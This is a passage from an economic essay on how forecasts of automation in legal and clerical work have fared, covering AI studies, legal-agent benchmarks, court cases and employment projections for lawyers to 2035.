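| Typists | 985,000 | 1,201,000 | 924,000 | 482,000 |
| All secretaries | 3,373,000 | 4,562,000 | 3,944,000 | 3,368,000 |
| Paralegals | 83,000 | 301,000 | 145,000 | 141,000 |
| Lawyers | 582,000 | 784,000 | 763,000 | 676,000 |

(These counts of lawyers are much lower than Moini's, probably because hers include everyone with a licence.)

The analysts' forecasts were more accurate than the simple trend in every row of the table, mostly because nearly every trend was too high. The paralegal forecast was within 3 percent of the actual number. Extending the 1980s boom would have predicted twice as many paralegals as there were.

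The number of legal secretaries, who are included in the second row, rose 13 percent, from 263,000 to 296,000. The bureau had forecast about twice that increase. Personal computers had reached most lawyers' desks by then, but the occupation was still growing.

To find out why each forecast missed, Alpert and Auyer reran the bureau's calculation in two ways. One used the true size of each industry with the forecast share of each occupation within it, and the other used the true shares with the forecast sizes. For typists, the error was 129 percent with the true industry sizes but only 12 percent with the true shares. The bureau's mistake was almost entirely in forecasting what share of each industry's workers would be typists.

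The result for lawyers was the reverse. Using the true industry sizes cut the error from 13 percent to under 2 percent. The analysts knew roughly how many lawyers an industry of a given size would employ, but they expected the industries that employ lawyers to grow much faster than they did. They made the forecast in about 1990, just as the twenty-year boom in legal services was ending. The bureau's error over lawyers therefore came mostly from overestimating demand, which fits the evidence that laws drove the boom more than machines did.

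The paralegal forecast was accurate partly by luck. The analysts overestimated growth in the industries that hire paralegals but underestimated how heavily those industries would use them, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. A close match in the target year is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood the occupation.

The bureau failed to forecast most occupational declines. Of the 338 occupations that Alpert and Auyer scored, 106 shrank, and the bureau had expected only 32 of those to shrink. It wasn't biased towards growth overall, since it forecast that total employment would grow by 15.3 percent and the actual figure was 21.7. Its analysts tended to put every occupation near the average, so they missed the steepest rises as well as the steepest falls. An official forecast of slow growth therefore gives people in an occupation little assurance that it won't shrink.

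### Document review and the armies of lawyers

Around 2011, newspapers began to report that software would replace many of the lawyers who read documents for lawsuits. The claim was plausible because discovery was expensive and much of it was repetitive reading. Bessen, in *The Atlantic*, cites a study in which software found 95 percent of the relevant documents and people found 51 percent.

But he points out that lawyers and paralegals did not end up unemployed. Discovery software had become a billion-dollar business since the late 1990s. Since 2000, the country had added about a quarter of a million lawyers and more than 50,000 paralegals and other legal support workers, whose jobs grew faster than the labour force as a whole.

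His figures are good evidence against mass replacement but weaker evidence that the software had no effect. Paralegal jobs grew by about 4.5 percent a year between 1988 and 2000. If the 50,000 new jobs were added to the bureau's 141,000 over about fifteen years, growth had slowed to around 2 percent a year. His category is somewhat broader than the bureau's, so the true rate would be even lower. Software may have caused some of this slowdown, and the end of the legal boom probably caused some too.

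Remus and Levy found that the lawyers spent very little of their time reviewing documents, which is the simplest explanation for why the lawyers kept their jobs. Full-time reviewers, such as temporary lawyers hired for one case, had more to lose, but their losses would barely change the totals for the whole profession.

### A 94 percent chance of automation

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They put it at 94 percent for paralegals and 3.5 percent for lawyers. Their main finding was that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk, meaning a probability above 70 percent.

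*The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021) describes how Frey and Osborne made their estimates. They held a workshop with machine learning researchers, who helped them label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those 70, using a government database that describes each job, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for every occupation on the list. The paralegal figure therefore measures how closely a paralegal's work resembled jobs that the researchers thought computers could do. It doesn't account for what the computers would cost, whether law firms would buy them, or whether clients would ask for more legal work if it got cheaper.

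Other researchers using the same data got much smaller numbers. Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk, after allowing for differences in the tasks that people in the same occupation do. Stephany and Lorenz think that most of the gap comes from the choice of statistical model. Suppose that 60 percent of experts think computers could do a certain job. A model that accepts only yes or no will record it as a yes, and will then push its estimates for similar jobs towards 100 percent. A model that accepts fractions will record 0.6, which is below the 70 percent threshold for high risk.

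The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 277,000 paralegals in 2012 and 354,000 in 2022, a rise of 28 percent. Over the same period, the number of lawyers rose by about 9 percent, from 760,000 to 826,000. Paralegal jobs, which had been given a 94 percent probability of automation, therefore grew about three times as fast as lawyers' jobs, which had been given 3.5 percent.

That does not yet refute Frey and Osborne. Their forecast was for the next decade or two, to about 2033, and generative AI arrived in the last months of the period just measured. Their 3.5 percent estimate for lawyers may turn out to be the bigger mistake. In the winter of 2017–18, Stephany and Lorenz asked 35 Austrian experts which jobs technology would change significantly within ten years. The results pointed to routine clerical work on computers, and Stephany and Lorenz concluded that professional work with complex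 information was much safer. ChatGPT was released within five years, and by 2026 most American lawyers were using AI.

### Why careful people got it wrong

Many forecasters correctly predicted what machines would do but were wrong about when. Roessner's team expected software to write software by 1998. AI models now do that routinely, more than 25 years later. Hunt and Hunt rightly doubted that it would happen in the 1990s, noting that AI had been in research laboratories since the 1950s and had produced little.

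They made the opposite mistake about personal computers. They took the 1985 sales slump as a sign that people had expected too much of the machines, and cited a consulting firm's 1984 report that the long-term business market for small computers had been vastly exaggerated. Yet by 1995 most American lawyers had a computer.

Another common mistake was to assume that offices would achieve all the savings a machine made possible. Leontief and Duchin's estimate of an 80 percent saving seems to have come from a 1978 trade magazine, which said that word processing could raise output by 500 to 1,000 percent. They also cited a study of a Wall Street law firm that suggested savings of up to 50 percent, and one of a research organisation that found 20 percent. They chose the most optimistic figure and applied it to firms of every size. Hunt and Hunt gave the example of an office with one secretary.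 If a word processor saves her two hours a day, she does other things with the time, and the firm still employs one secretary.

Even after offices adopt a machine, it can fail to cut jobs if it makes the work cheaper and people then want more of it. Roessner's team left this out. Their figures imply that the number of tellers at American banks would fall 29 percent, from about 411,000 in 1980 to 290,000 in 2000. The bureau counted 497,000 tellers in 1984 and 555,000 in 2000, a rise of 12 percent while cash machines spread across the country. Extending the past trend would also have been wrong. Bank employment had nearly doubled between 1967 and 1982, and growth at that rate would have more than doubled the number of tellers between 1980 and 2000. Leontief and Duchin likewise assumed that word processors would create no lasting new work, such as extra drafts, but merger contracts more than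 doubled in length after 1994.

Filing shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The bureau expected the number of file clerks to rise by 3 percent between 1984 and 1995, but it rose by 31 percent. Computers had made it much easier to produce paper, and clerks had to file it.

The bureau's worst forecasts came when it trusted a trend that was about to reverse, as it did with computer operators, who ran the large machines in data centres. Their share of bank jobs more than doubled between 1970 and 1978, and it seemed obvious that more computers would need more operators. The bureau forecast a 76 percent rise in operators between 1982 and 1995, and Hunt and Hunt also expected computer-related clerical jobs to keep growing rapidly. The number of operators rose from 241,000 in 1984 to 275,000 in 1988, but was back to 241,000 in 2000, by which time ordinary workers were running their own computers.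 That change hurt both operators and typists, although operators had looked safer.

Forecasters can just as easily misjudge the overall pace of change. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) found that the mix of American jobs changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. Forecasters in every decade have tended to say that change is faster than ever, but those who expected an upheaval in this period were usually wrong. The same economists see signs that the pace has picked up again recently, including a 25 percent fall in retail sales jobs in a decade. If they are right, a forecaster who assumes that the slow change of 1990 to 2017 will continue could make the same mistake as one who assumed in 1970 that the number of secretaries would keep growing.

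## How AI models differ from earlier document machines

Printing presses, typewriters and word processors reproduced or revised text that a person had already composed, and a typewriter needed someone to type every page. On the view that AI is a new kind of machine, it removes both limits. An AI model can look up the law, draft a contract and check the draft against its sources. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own by opening files and running software, can do all of this with nobody at the keyboard.

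Earlier tools already did some of what AI models do. Printed forms and stored paragraphs supplied ready-made wording, and by 2012 software was sorting the relevant documents in a lawsuit from the rest. But those tools affected only a small part of a lawyer's day, much less than AI does.

### How much of a lawyer's day each machine could touch

The most detailed figures come from lawyers' bills. For *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), Remus and Levy analysed invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. The invoices for 2014 alone came to $2.31 billion. Lawyers had labelled each piece of work with one of 114 standard codes. Remus and Levy grouped these codes into thirteen kinds of work and estimated how much time the software of their day could save on each.

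| Kind of work | Share of hours, firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Share of hours, smaller firms | Time software could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents in lawsuits | 4.1% | 3.6% | 85% |
| Managing cases | 3.7% | 5.6% | 19% |
| Drafting documents | 5.0% | 4.0% | 19% |
| Due diligence (checking a company before a deal) | 2.0% | 3.4% | 19% |
| Legal research | 0.5% | 0.4% | 19% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 27.0% | 19% |
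| Legal writing, such as briefs | 11.4% | 17.7% | 5% |
| Managing documents | 0.4% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Investigating facts | 9.2% | 9.6% | 5% |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Negotiating | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Other communication | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 14.5% | 5% |

The savings in the last column are rough. Remus and Levy deliberately set the 85 percent high to avoid underestimating the software. They took the 19 percent from a study of a bank that computerised part of its paperwork, and the 5 percent from a study of electronic medical records. Multiplying each saving by its share of hours gives a total of just under 14 percent for the largest firms. *Legal automation is more of a perception than reality, research claims*, in the Global Legal Post, reported the result as slightly more than 13 percent and put the slower, year-by-year effect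 at 2.5 percent.

The same table gives a rough idea of how much of lawyers' work each machine could help with. Typewriters and word processors helped with drafting and legal writing, which together took 16 percent of lawyers' hours in the largest firms and 22 percent in smaller ones. Lawyers spent most of that time deciding what to say, which the machines did not speed up. Discovery software helped with the 4 percent of hours that lawyers spent reviewing documents. AI models can help with the tasks in all of the first eight rows, which are mainly reading, thinking and writing. These tasks took 56 percent of hours in the largest firms and 62 percent in smaller ones.

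The remaining rows limit how much time AI can save. If AI did everything in the first eight rows instantly, a lawyer in a large firm would still have to work 44 percent of her hours, so she could handle at most 2.3 times as many cases. The tenfold gain that Lichtenberg uses to explain the Jevons paradox would require AI to also take over more than three-quarters of the time lawyers spend with clients, witnesses, opponents and judges.

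Some of that time may be easier to automate than the table suggests. Remus and Levy expected software to save little time on investigating facts because so much of it involves talking to people. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in public defence, representing criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer. The interviewees thought AI could help most with sifting through evidence, such as large volumes of digital records. They thought it was least suited to courtroom work and defence strategy, although analysis and strategy is the largest single item on corporate lawyers' bills.

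Earlier software mostly affected junior lawyers' work. Lawyers in their first two years at the largest firms spent 8.5 percent of their billed hours reviewing documents, while partners spent 1.1 percent. But the work in the first eight rows takes up 54 percent of these junior lawyers' hours and 56 percent of the hours of both more experienced associates and partners. AI can therefore affect about the same share of everyone's time, although a partner's analysis is probably harder to hand over than a beginner's.

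Clients dislike paying for research, so firms often bill it as strategy, which helps explain why research makes up only half a percent of the hours in billing records. The records leave out temporary lawyers and the roughly 40 percent of lawyers who practise alone. They also leave out unbilled work such as finding clients, which takes up much of the day in many small firms and which AI might also speed up.

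### What happened when law students used AI

The earliest controlled experiment suggested that AI, like the typewriter, mainly made work faster. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students realistic legal tasks and randomly chose who could use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. They timed the students, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 saved a lot of time, about as much for fast students as for slow ones. It improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, and the weakest students improved most.

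Newer models also improved the quality of the work. In a 2025 trial, 127 students at two law schools completed six assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a product that looks up legal sources before it answers. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview raised quality by about 10 to 28 percent on four of the assignments, and Vincent AI by 8 to 15 percent. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the paper on the trial, reports that both tools also kept the time savings of the older models.

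By April 2026 the gain had grown again. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent in a trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models. The comparison group was unusual, though, because its students could also use AI. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, one group used AI from the start, while the other could use it only at the end, to edit.

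The same trial tested the worry that junior lawyers will stop learning if AI does their early work. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains that the students who used AI early did better later, even after they lost access to it. He thinks AI helped them understand the legal rules, but he warns of risks in using it to revise finished work. The result is encouraging, but a short trial can't show what happens to a lawyer who relies on AI for the first five years of practice.

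How the tool presents its answer also matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI that highlighted passages of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved quality. The most likely reason is that careful readers check a summary against the original, while highlights point them to the relevant passages.

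The paper's own experiment tested an assistant for checking whether a creditor's papers support a default judgment, which the creditor can request when someone sued over a debt never replies. Courts handle huge numbers of these requests. People who used the assistant were faster and more accurate. Fewer experiments have involved working lawyers than students, and one of those the paper lists had only four lawyers.

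### Agents that do the whole task

In all of these experiments a person still did the work and AI helped. Agents are a better test of the view that AI is a new kind of document machine, because they produce the finished document. The main test of agents comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. In one of its tasks, the agent receives the contracts of a company that is up for sale and must report which ones contain terms that a change of owner would trigger. Graders compare the report with a checklist, and the agent passes only if the report meets every item.

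Progress on this test has been fast. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that the best agent passed about 7 percent of the tasks in May 2026 and 25 percent in October. On a revised version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 27 percent in November, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). Gemini averaged 29 minutes and $10.55 per task. Muse Ember, in second place, passed 25 percent and averaged about six minutes and 12 cents per task.

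A pass rate of 27 percent makes the agents look worse than they are. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of all checklist items. If it had that chance of meeting each item in a 35-item task, its chance of meeting all of them, and so passing, would be 0.963^35, or about 27 percent. The average report would miss between one and two items. Real mistakes probably cluster in the harder tasks, but the calculation shows how an agent can meet nearly every item and still fail most tasks.

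Nobody knows how a human lawyer would score, because no lawyers have done the 1,251 tasks in the public version of the test under controlled conditions (*Parthenon Law*, 2026). Many lawyers would presumably miss an item or two as well. AI models also grade the answers, so some of the passes and failures are probably wrong.

Other tests give the same picture of strong parts and unreliable wholes. On short questions of legal reasoning, the best score rose from about 64 percent in early 2023 to 89 percent in October 2026. On a test that requires a complete answer to a research question, the best agent went from 48 to 55 percent between July and October. But on a set of long legal problems from micro1, no model completed a single one in full. (Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which publishes several of these tests, though they reach the same conclusion from the tests of others.)

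The agents' scores hardly vary across kinds of law. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.0 percent of the items in tasks on wills and family wealth, 96.2 percent in litigation and 97.3 percent in company mergers. Stored paragraphs, by contrast, helped most with documents that lawyers write repeatedly, such as wills. The similar scores support Amodei's point about breadth, at least within law, since a lawyer who moves from one field to another would find AI about equally good at both.

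#### Checking as the new operator's job

Agents write much faster than lawyers can check their work. *Parthenon Law* estimates that an average task in Harvey's test would take a lawyer 12.6 hours and an agent about ten minutes, making the agent around 70 times as fast. It bases both figures on the difficulty of the tasks, since nobody timed the lawyers or the agents. The paper concludes that the agents are useful but not yet ready to work alone, because a lawyer still has to review the draft.

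Suppose the lawyer's review takes three hours. The task then takes 3 hours and 10 minutes instead of 12.6 hours, so the lawyer and the agent together are four times as fast as the lawyer alone, not 70. If the review takes only half an hour, they are 19 times as fast. With the three-hour review, a faster agent would save almost no time, because nearly all the remaining time is the lawyer's. With the half-hour review, even an instant agent would only raise the speed-up from 19 times to about 25.

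Hua makes a similar argument about office work in general. He expects the main limit to move from producing text to judging it, so that people who used to write become something like auditors. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) asks when agents will be good enough for the lawyer to give their work only a quick check. This question matters more for lawyers' hours than the agents' speed does. It also shows that AI has not yet removed the operator. Each document still takes somebody's time, as each typed page did, but that person now reads instead of typing.

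### Invented cases and who answers for them

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. Their brief cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI but held them responsible for checking the accuracy of what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper, including a person without a lawyer, vouches after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis.

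Lawyers were also responsible for their typists' errors, but those were easier to catch. A mistyped word usually looks like a mistake, whereas a case invented by an AI model has a plausible name, date and court. Scriveners checked a copy by reading it aloud against the original, but an AI model's draft has no original to check against, so the lawyer has to look up every case.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that commercial legal AI products hallucinated, or stated something false or unsupported, on 17 to 33 percent of queries. General-purpose models invented legal sources far more often. The models tested are now out of date.

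The best current models produce far fewer hallucinations serious enough to mislead the reader. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the testing company's own version of Harvey's test, gives no credit for work that contains one. Astra for Law 6.2 led with a score of 20.8 percent. It belongs to a line that combines OpenAI's general model with settings and tools for legal work, which the company launched in September in *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026). It made 0.03 serious hallucinations per task, or about one in every 33 tasks.

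Other models did much worse on this measure. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 made 1.68 serious hallucinations per task, although it met slightly more of the checklist items than Astra for Law (96.0 against 94.4 percent). A lawyer who judged the two by how complete their reports looked would choose the wrong one. The test checks reports only against the files the agent received, so it does not measure how often a model invents court decisions.

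Even one bad report in 33 is a lot for a firm that produces thousands, and the cost of a mistake depends on what is at stake. Zhang and colleagues build this into a simple model of when a client lets its lawyers use AI. The client gains a fixed benefit b from AI, such as a lower bill, and expects to lose a small fraction ρ of the value of the matter v because of errors or leaks. It allows AI if

b ≥ ρ × v

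Suppose AI saves the client $2,000 and the expected loss is 0.1 percent of what is at stake. The client will allow AI on matters worth up to $2 million and forbid it on anything bigger. Zhang and colleagues have not measured these amounts, but some corporate clients do restrict AI in their instructions to law firms. If Zhang and colleagues are right, AI will spread last to the most valuable work, where careful review by a person also costs least relative to what is at stake.

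### Lola v. Skadden

The rules that reserve legal practice for lawyers are a stronger barrier than the fear of errors, at least for companies that want to serve the public directly. Those rules depend on what counts as practising law, and under a 2015 federal appeals court ruling, that category could shrink as machines improve.

In April 2012 David Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, began a fifteen-month job in North Carolina, reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden through a staffing agency. *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) reports that software had already marked most of the documents. Lola said he looked for search terms that Skadden had chosen, sorted the documents into categories that it had set, and sometimes blacked out passages under its instructions.

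Lola earned $25 an hour for 45 to 55 hours a week, with no overtime premium. American employers must normally pay one and a half times the usual rate beyond 40 hours, which would have given him an extra $63 to $188 a week, or roughly $4,000 to $12,000 over the whole job. But the overtime law exempts people practising law, and Skadden argued that he was. A federal district court agreed in 2014 and dismissed the case, noting that even writing a brief includes tasks that need little legal judgement, such as checking quotations.

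The appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that someone who does "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practising law. Both sides had accepted this at the hearing, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work*. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Lola's work was mechanical, because at that stage it had to take his description as true.

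Simon and colleagues think the ruling has large consequences, because as machines learn to do more legal tasks, fewer of those tasks will count as practising law. The profession's rules may not cover tasks that no longer count, and a company owned by people who aren't lawyers could then sell them. Kira Systems' *Implications of Lola v Skadden for document reviewers and their computer replacements* goes further, arguing that on a literal reading nothing a machine does can count as practising law without a licence, since anything it does is by definition something a machine can do. Kira sold software for reviewing contracts, so it had a commercial interest in this reading.

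There are good reasons to doubt that courts will go this far. The appeals court issued the ruling as a summary order, which does not bind later courts. The ruling also concerned overtime pay, not who may practise law, which each state decides. Later that year, in *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel*, a judge found that another temporary lawyer had been practising law. Law and the Workplace's *Federal Court Says Document Review by Contract Attorney Is Exempt Work* (2016) explains that the lawyer had marked some documents as key and commented on whether others were privileged, which required professional judgement.

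The word "entirely" also matters, because an agent that meets 96 percent of a checklist but completes only a quarter of the tasks cannot yet do them entirely. The test would therefore leave most legal work with lawyers for now. That could change quickly, since AI models can now mark key documents and spot privileged ones, which seemed to require a lawyer's judgement in *Henig*. If a court applied the same test in a few years, it might have to decide that drafting an ordinary lease was practising law in 2026 but no longer was. Judges would probably avoid that result by asking who takes responsibility for the work.

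### Which parts of the record need an operator

Deming argues that the typewriter created jobs because every page needed a typist. With AI, the link between pages and jobs holds only as long as people check every document. If agents passed 95 percent of Harvey's tasks, a firm might check one report in ten and could then produce twice as many without hiring anybody.

The personal computer is a better precedent, because it led lawyers to do typing they had previously given to others. AI could similarly lead clients to do legal work they have been giving to lawyers, and this may have begun. Shah and Levy could not compare self-represented litigants with a group that lacked AI, but Zhang and colleagues compare them with prisoners, who mostly can't use chatbots. By 2025, across 89 federal court districts, the share of cases with a self-represented party had risen 6.6 percentage points more among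 non-prisoners than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. About 90 percent of prisoners' petitions already had no lawyer, so that share had little room to rise, but the gap remains when the researchers measure the change in odds instead.

These litigants still do some of the work that a lawyer would have done. They have to decide whether to sue, and nobody checks the draft for them. Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often than others.

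Other parts of the historical record would still apply to a machine that needed no operator. The laws Congress passed after 1970 would have created disputes no matter who wrote the papers. Lawyers in Kansas kept the savings from printed forms because a published list set their fees, and a firm that charges fixed fees could do the same with AI. Offices also took years to reorganise after each machine arrived, mainly because of habits, contracts and training.

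In Reshef and Slattery's model of the arms race between opponents, making legal effort cheaper leaves each side's total spending on a lawsuit unchanged, even if AI supplies most of the effort. But in the past nearly all of that money went to people, because somebody had to write each extra motion. If AI agents write the extra motions, clients could keep spending as much on lawsuits as before while lawyers work fewer hours on them.

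## What each view predicts for legal jobs, and the figures so far

By autumn 2025 nearly 70 percent of American legal professionals used generative AI at work, yet the number of legal jobs has kept growing. Mehta (2026), in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*, reports that legal services (law firms and similar businesses, with all their staff) had 1,245,200 jobs in July 2026, a gain of 21,700 in a year. The industry added another 600 in August, its fifth month of growth in a row, according to Law360's *Legal Sector Hiring Grows For 5th Month, But At Slower Pace*. It now has about 3 percent more jobs than at its 2023 peak, which was slightly under 1,208,100, according to Best Law Firms' *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?*

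Those totals combine lawyers with their staff. Counts by occupation separate them but are published later. The 2024 figures and the projections below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* and *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, and from *National Employment Trends* on O*NET, a public database of occupations.

| Job | 2000 | 2024 | Projected for 2034 | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
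| Lawyers | 676,000 | 864,800 | 900,700 | +4% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 141,000 | 376,200 | 376,800 | 0% |
| Legal secretaries | 296,000 | 156,300 | 147,300 | −6% |

Between 2022 and 2024 the number of lawyers grew by about 5 percent and the number of paralegals by about 6 percent. These figures are weak evidence of how today's AI affects legal jobs, because fewer than 35 percent of legal professionals were using it in 2024.

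From 2000 to 2024, the number of legal secretaries per 100 lawyers fell from 44 to 18, while the number of paralegals rose from 21 to 44. Their combined number changed little, from 65 to 62. Some of the shift may be a change of label, since the paralegal category now includes legal assistants, and some firms may use that title for people they once called secretaries.

Lawyers' pay has also grown faster than pay overall. Their median pay rose 5.6 percent, from $151,160 in May 2024 to $159,670 a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Median pay rose 3.1 percent for paralegals and 3.0 percent for all jobs. The rise in both lawyers' pay and the number of lawyers suggests that demand for them grew faster than supply, but one year of data is weak evidence.

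### New graduates and support staff

A firm that needs fewer junior lawyers can hire fewer graduates without dismissing anybody, so graduate hiring should react before total employment does, and it appears to have done so. Mehta reports National Association for Law Placement figures showing that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025, about 540 fewer than from the class of 2024. This was the first fall at firms of that size since the class of 2014.

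Hiring of new graduates at the largest firms fell by 7.5 percent, but the class of 2025 was also 7.0 percent smaller than the class of 2024. The firms' share of the class barely changed, from 18.3 to 18.2 percent, so the smaller class explains almost the entire drop. AI can't explain the smaller class, because most of its members started law school in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. A record 84.6 percent of graduates found jobs for which they needed, or would be expected to get, a law licence.

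A second survey found that 141 American and Canadian firms hired 3,296 associates from other employers and 3,039 straight out of law school in 2025. Firms that use AI for first drafts might well prefer people with enough experience to check the drafts. But Mehta gives no figures for earlier years, so the preference may not be new.

Some firms have cut staff. Mehta (2026), in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*, attributes these selective cuts to mergers, technology and new strategies, which makes it hard to say how many jobs AI eliminated. Merged firms need only one accounts department, whether or not they use AI. Outsourcing also makes AI's effect harder to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to reduce paralegals' share of jobs by taking over research and document preparation, but it expects the share held by title searchers and some other support workers to fall because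 law firms will hand their work to outside companies, where people will still do it.

### What the official projections assume

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its growth forecast for paralegals, but its forecast for lawyers is little changed. Its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) projected growth of 5.2 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals between 2023 and 2033. A year later, the projections were 4 percent and almost zero. The newest projection for lawyers, covering 2025 to 2035, is back at 5 percent, according to The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026), a guide to AI tools for professionals.

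The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects much worse for general clerical work. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows office and administrative support losing 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, by 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent. Typists rank first in the bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, with a projected fall from 40,400 to 26,500, compared with 985,000 typists in 1988.

The projected 6 percent fall in the number of legal secretaries looks too small. The number fell 47 percent between 2000 and 2024, or about 2.6 percent a year. At that rate there would be about 120,000 in 2034, some 27,000 fewer than the bureau expects, even without any extra effect from AI. The bureau's past forecasts for shrinking occupations also tended to be too close to the average.

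These projections can't show which of the four views is right, because the bureau's method excludes some possible outcomes from the start. The bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. It also says that its employment projections would not change if AI raised productivity equally in every industry. It warns that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than in the past. Amodei predicts that kind of acceleration, so a reassuring projection is not evidence against his view.

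The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for particular occupations to account for AI, and legal services is one of the areas where it has made most of these changes. But it makes them only when the evidence is convincing, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. A change that starts quickly will therefore tend to appear in the projections late.

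### White-collar jobs outside the law

The bureau has flagged 18 occupations as exposed to AI, which together account for about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Customer service representatives and certain kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs.

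AI may have caused some of these losses, but the totals can't show how many. Companies that hired too many people in 2020–22 would have cut back anyway. Legal services, where AI use is now common, has kept adding jobs.

The economist Gad Levanon compared occupations within the same industries. Clerical jobs turned sharply downward between 2015–19 and 2023–25. Jobs for customer service representatives, for example, went from growing 3.2 percent a year to shrinking 4.2 percent. Growth in lawyer jobs rose from 1.8 to 2.5 percent a year. Levanon also compared job growth with the two best-known rankings of occupations by how much of their work AI could help with. Scores in one, which puts lawyers near the top, had a weak positive correlation with job growth (0.28), and scores in the other had almost none (0.05).

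He argues that a job is vulnerable when someone can specify and check its output without much judgement or responsibility. Once software does the routine work, a records clerk has almost nothing left to do, unlike a manager. He expects paralegals to come under pressure next. Secretaries are an exception, since their numbers went from shrinking 2.5 percent a year to growing 0.9 percent. He guesses that earlier software had already removed their routine tasks. Growth in medical secretaries may also help explain the change, because the Daily Herald reports that the number of secretaries outside medical, legal and executive offices fell by 1.8 percent in the year to May 2025.

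Levanon says his method cannot tie the timing of the break to generative AI, because a general slowdown in white-collar hiring came at the same time. His data also pool three years, so they contain little from 2025 and nothing from 2026.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published its own ranking, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five existing measures. The bureau warns that a high score is not a forecast of job losses. Three of the five measures are based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier, before agents could draft a legal report on their own.

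### Four forecasts for lawyers in 2035

Each view's forecast starts from the same figure, the 864,800 lawyers in 2024. The employment formula needs two more terms. G is the growth in demand from a larger economy, and L is the change in demand from new laws or rules. Lawyers' share of all jobs has been roughly flat since 1990, so G can follow the workforce, which would grow by about 4 percent by 2035 at the bureau's rate.

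lawyers in 2035 = 864,800 × G × L × u^(1−e)

As before, u is the fraction of the labour that each piece of work still needs, and e is the price elasticity of demand. If AI halves the time a lawyer spends on 30 percent of the job, u is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. If AI cuts the time spent on 80 percent of the job to a fifth, u is 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36. In the second case, before any growth in the economy, employment falls to 0.6 times its original level if e is 0.5 and rises to 1.67 times that level if e is 1.5. The table sets L to 1.

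| View | Assumption about demand | u = 0.85 | u = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | e = 1.5 | 976,000 | 1,499,000 |
| Institutions | e = 1 | 899,000 | 899,000 |
| Displacement | e = 0.5 | 829,000 | 540,000 |
| New-kind | e = 1.5, but clients do three-quarters of the work without lawyers | Not its scenario | 375,000 |

The elasticities are illustrative because nobody has measured the elasticity for legal work. Deming holds the displacement view of clerical jobs but is much less sure about lawyers, so the third row applies his farming argument more widely than he does.

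The bureau's projection of 900,700 for 2034 is almost the same as the figure in the institutions row. In effect, the bureau assumes that AI will not change the number of lawyers, either because it saves little time or because extra work takes up the time saved.

With u at 0.85, the views differ by fewer than 150,000 lawyers, and a change in the law could easily shift a forecast by more. If new legislation raised demand by a fifth (L = 1.2), the institutions forecast would rise to 1,079,000. If states let companies and nonprofits take over a fifth of lawyers' work (L = 0.8), it would fall to 720,000. A fifth is not extreme, since legal services' share of employment grew by about 47 percent a decade between 1970 and 1990.

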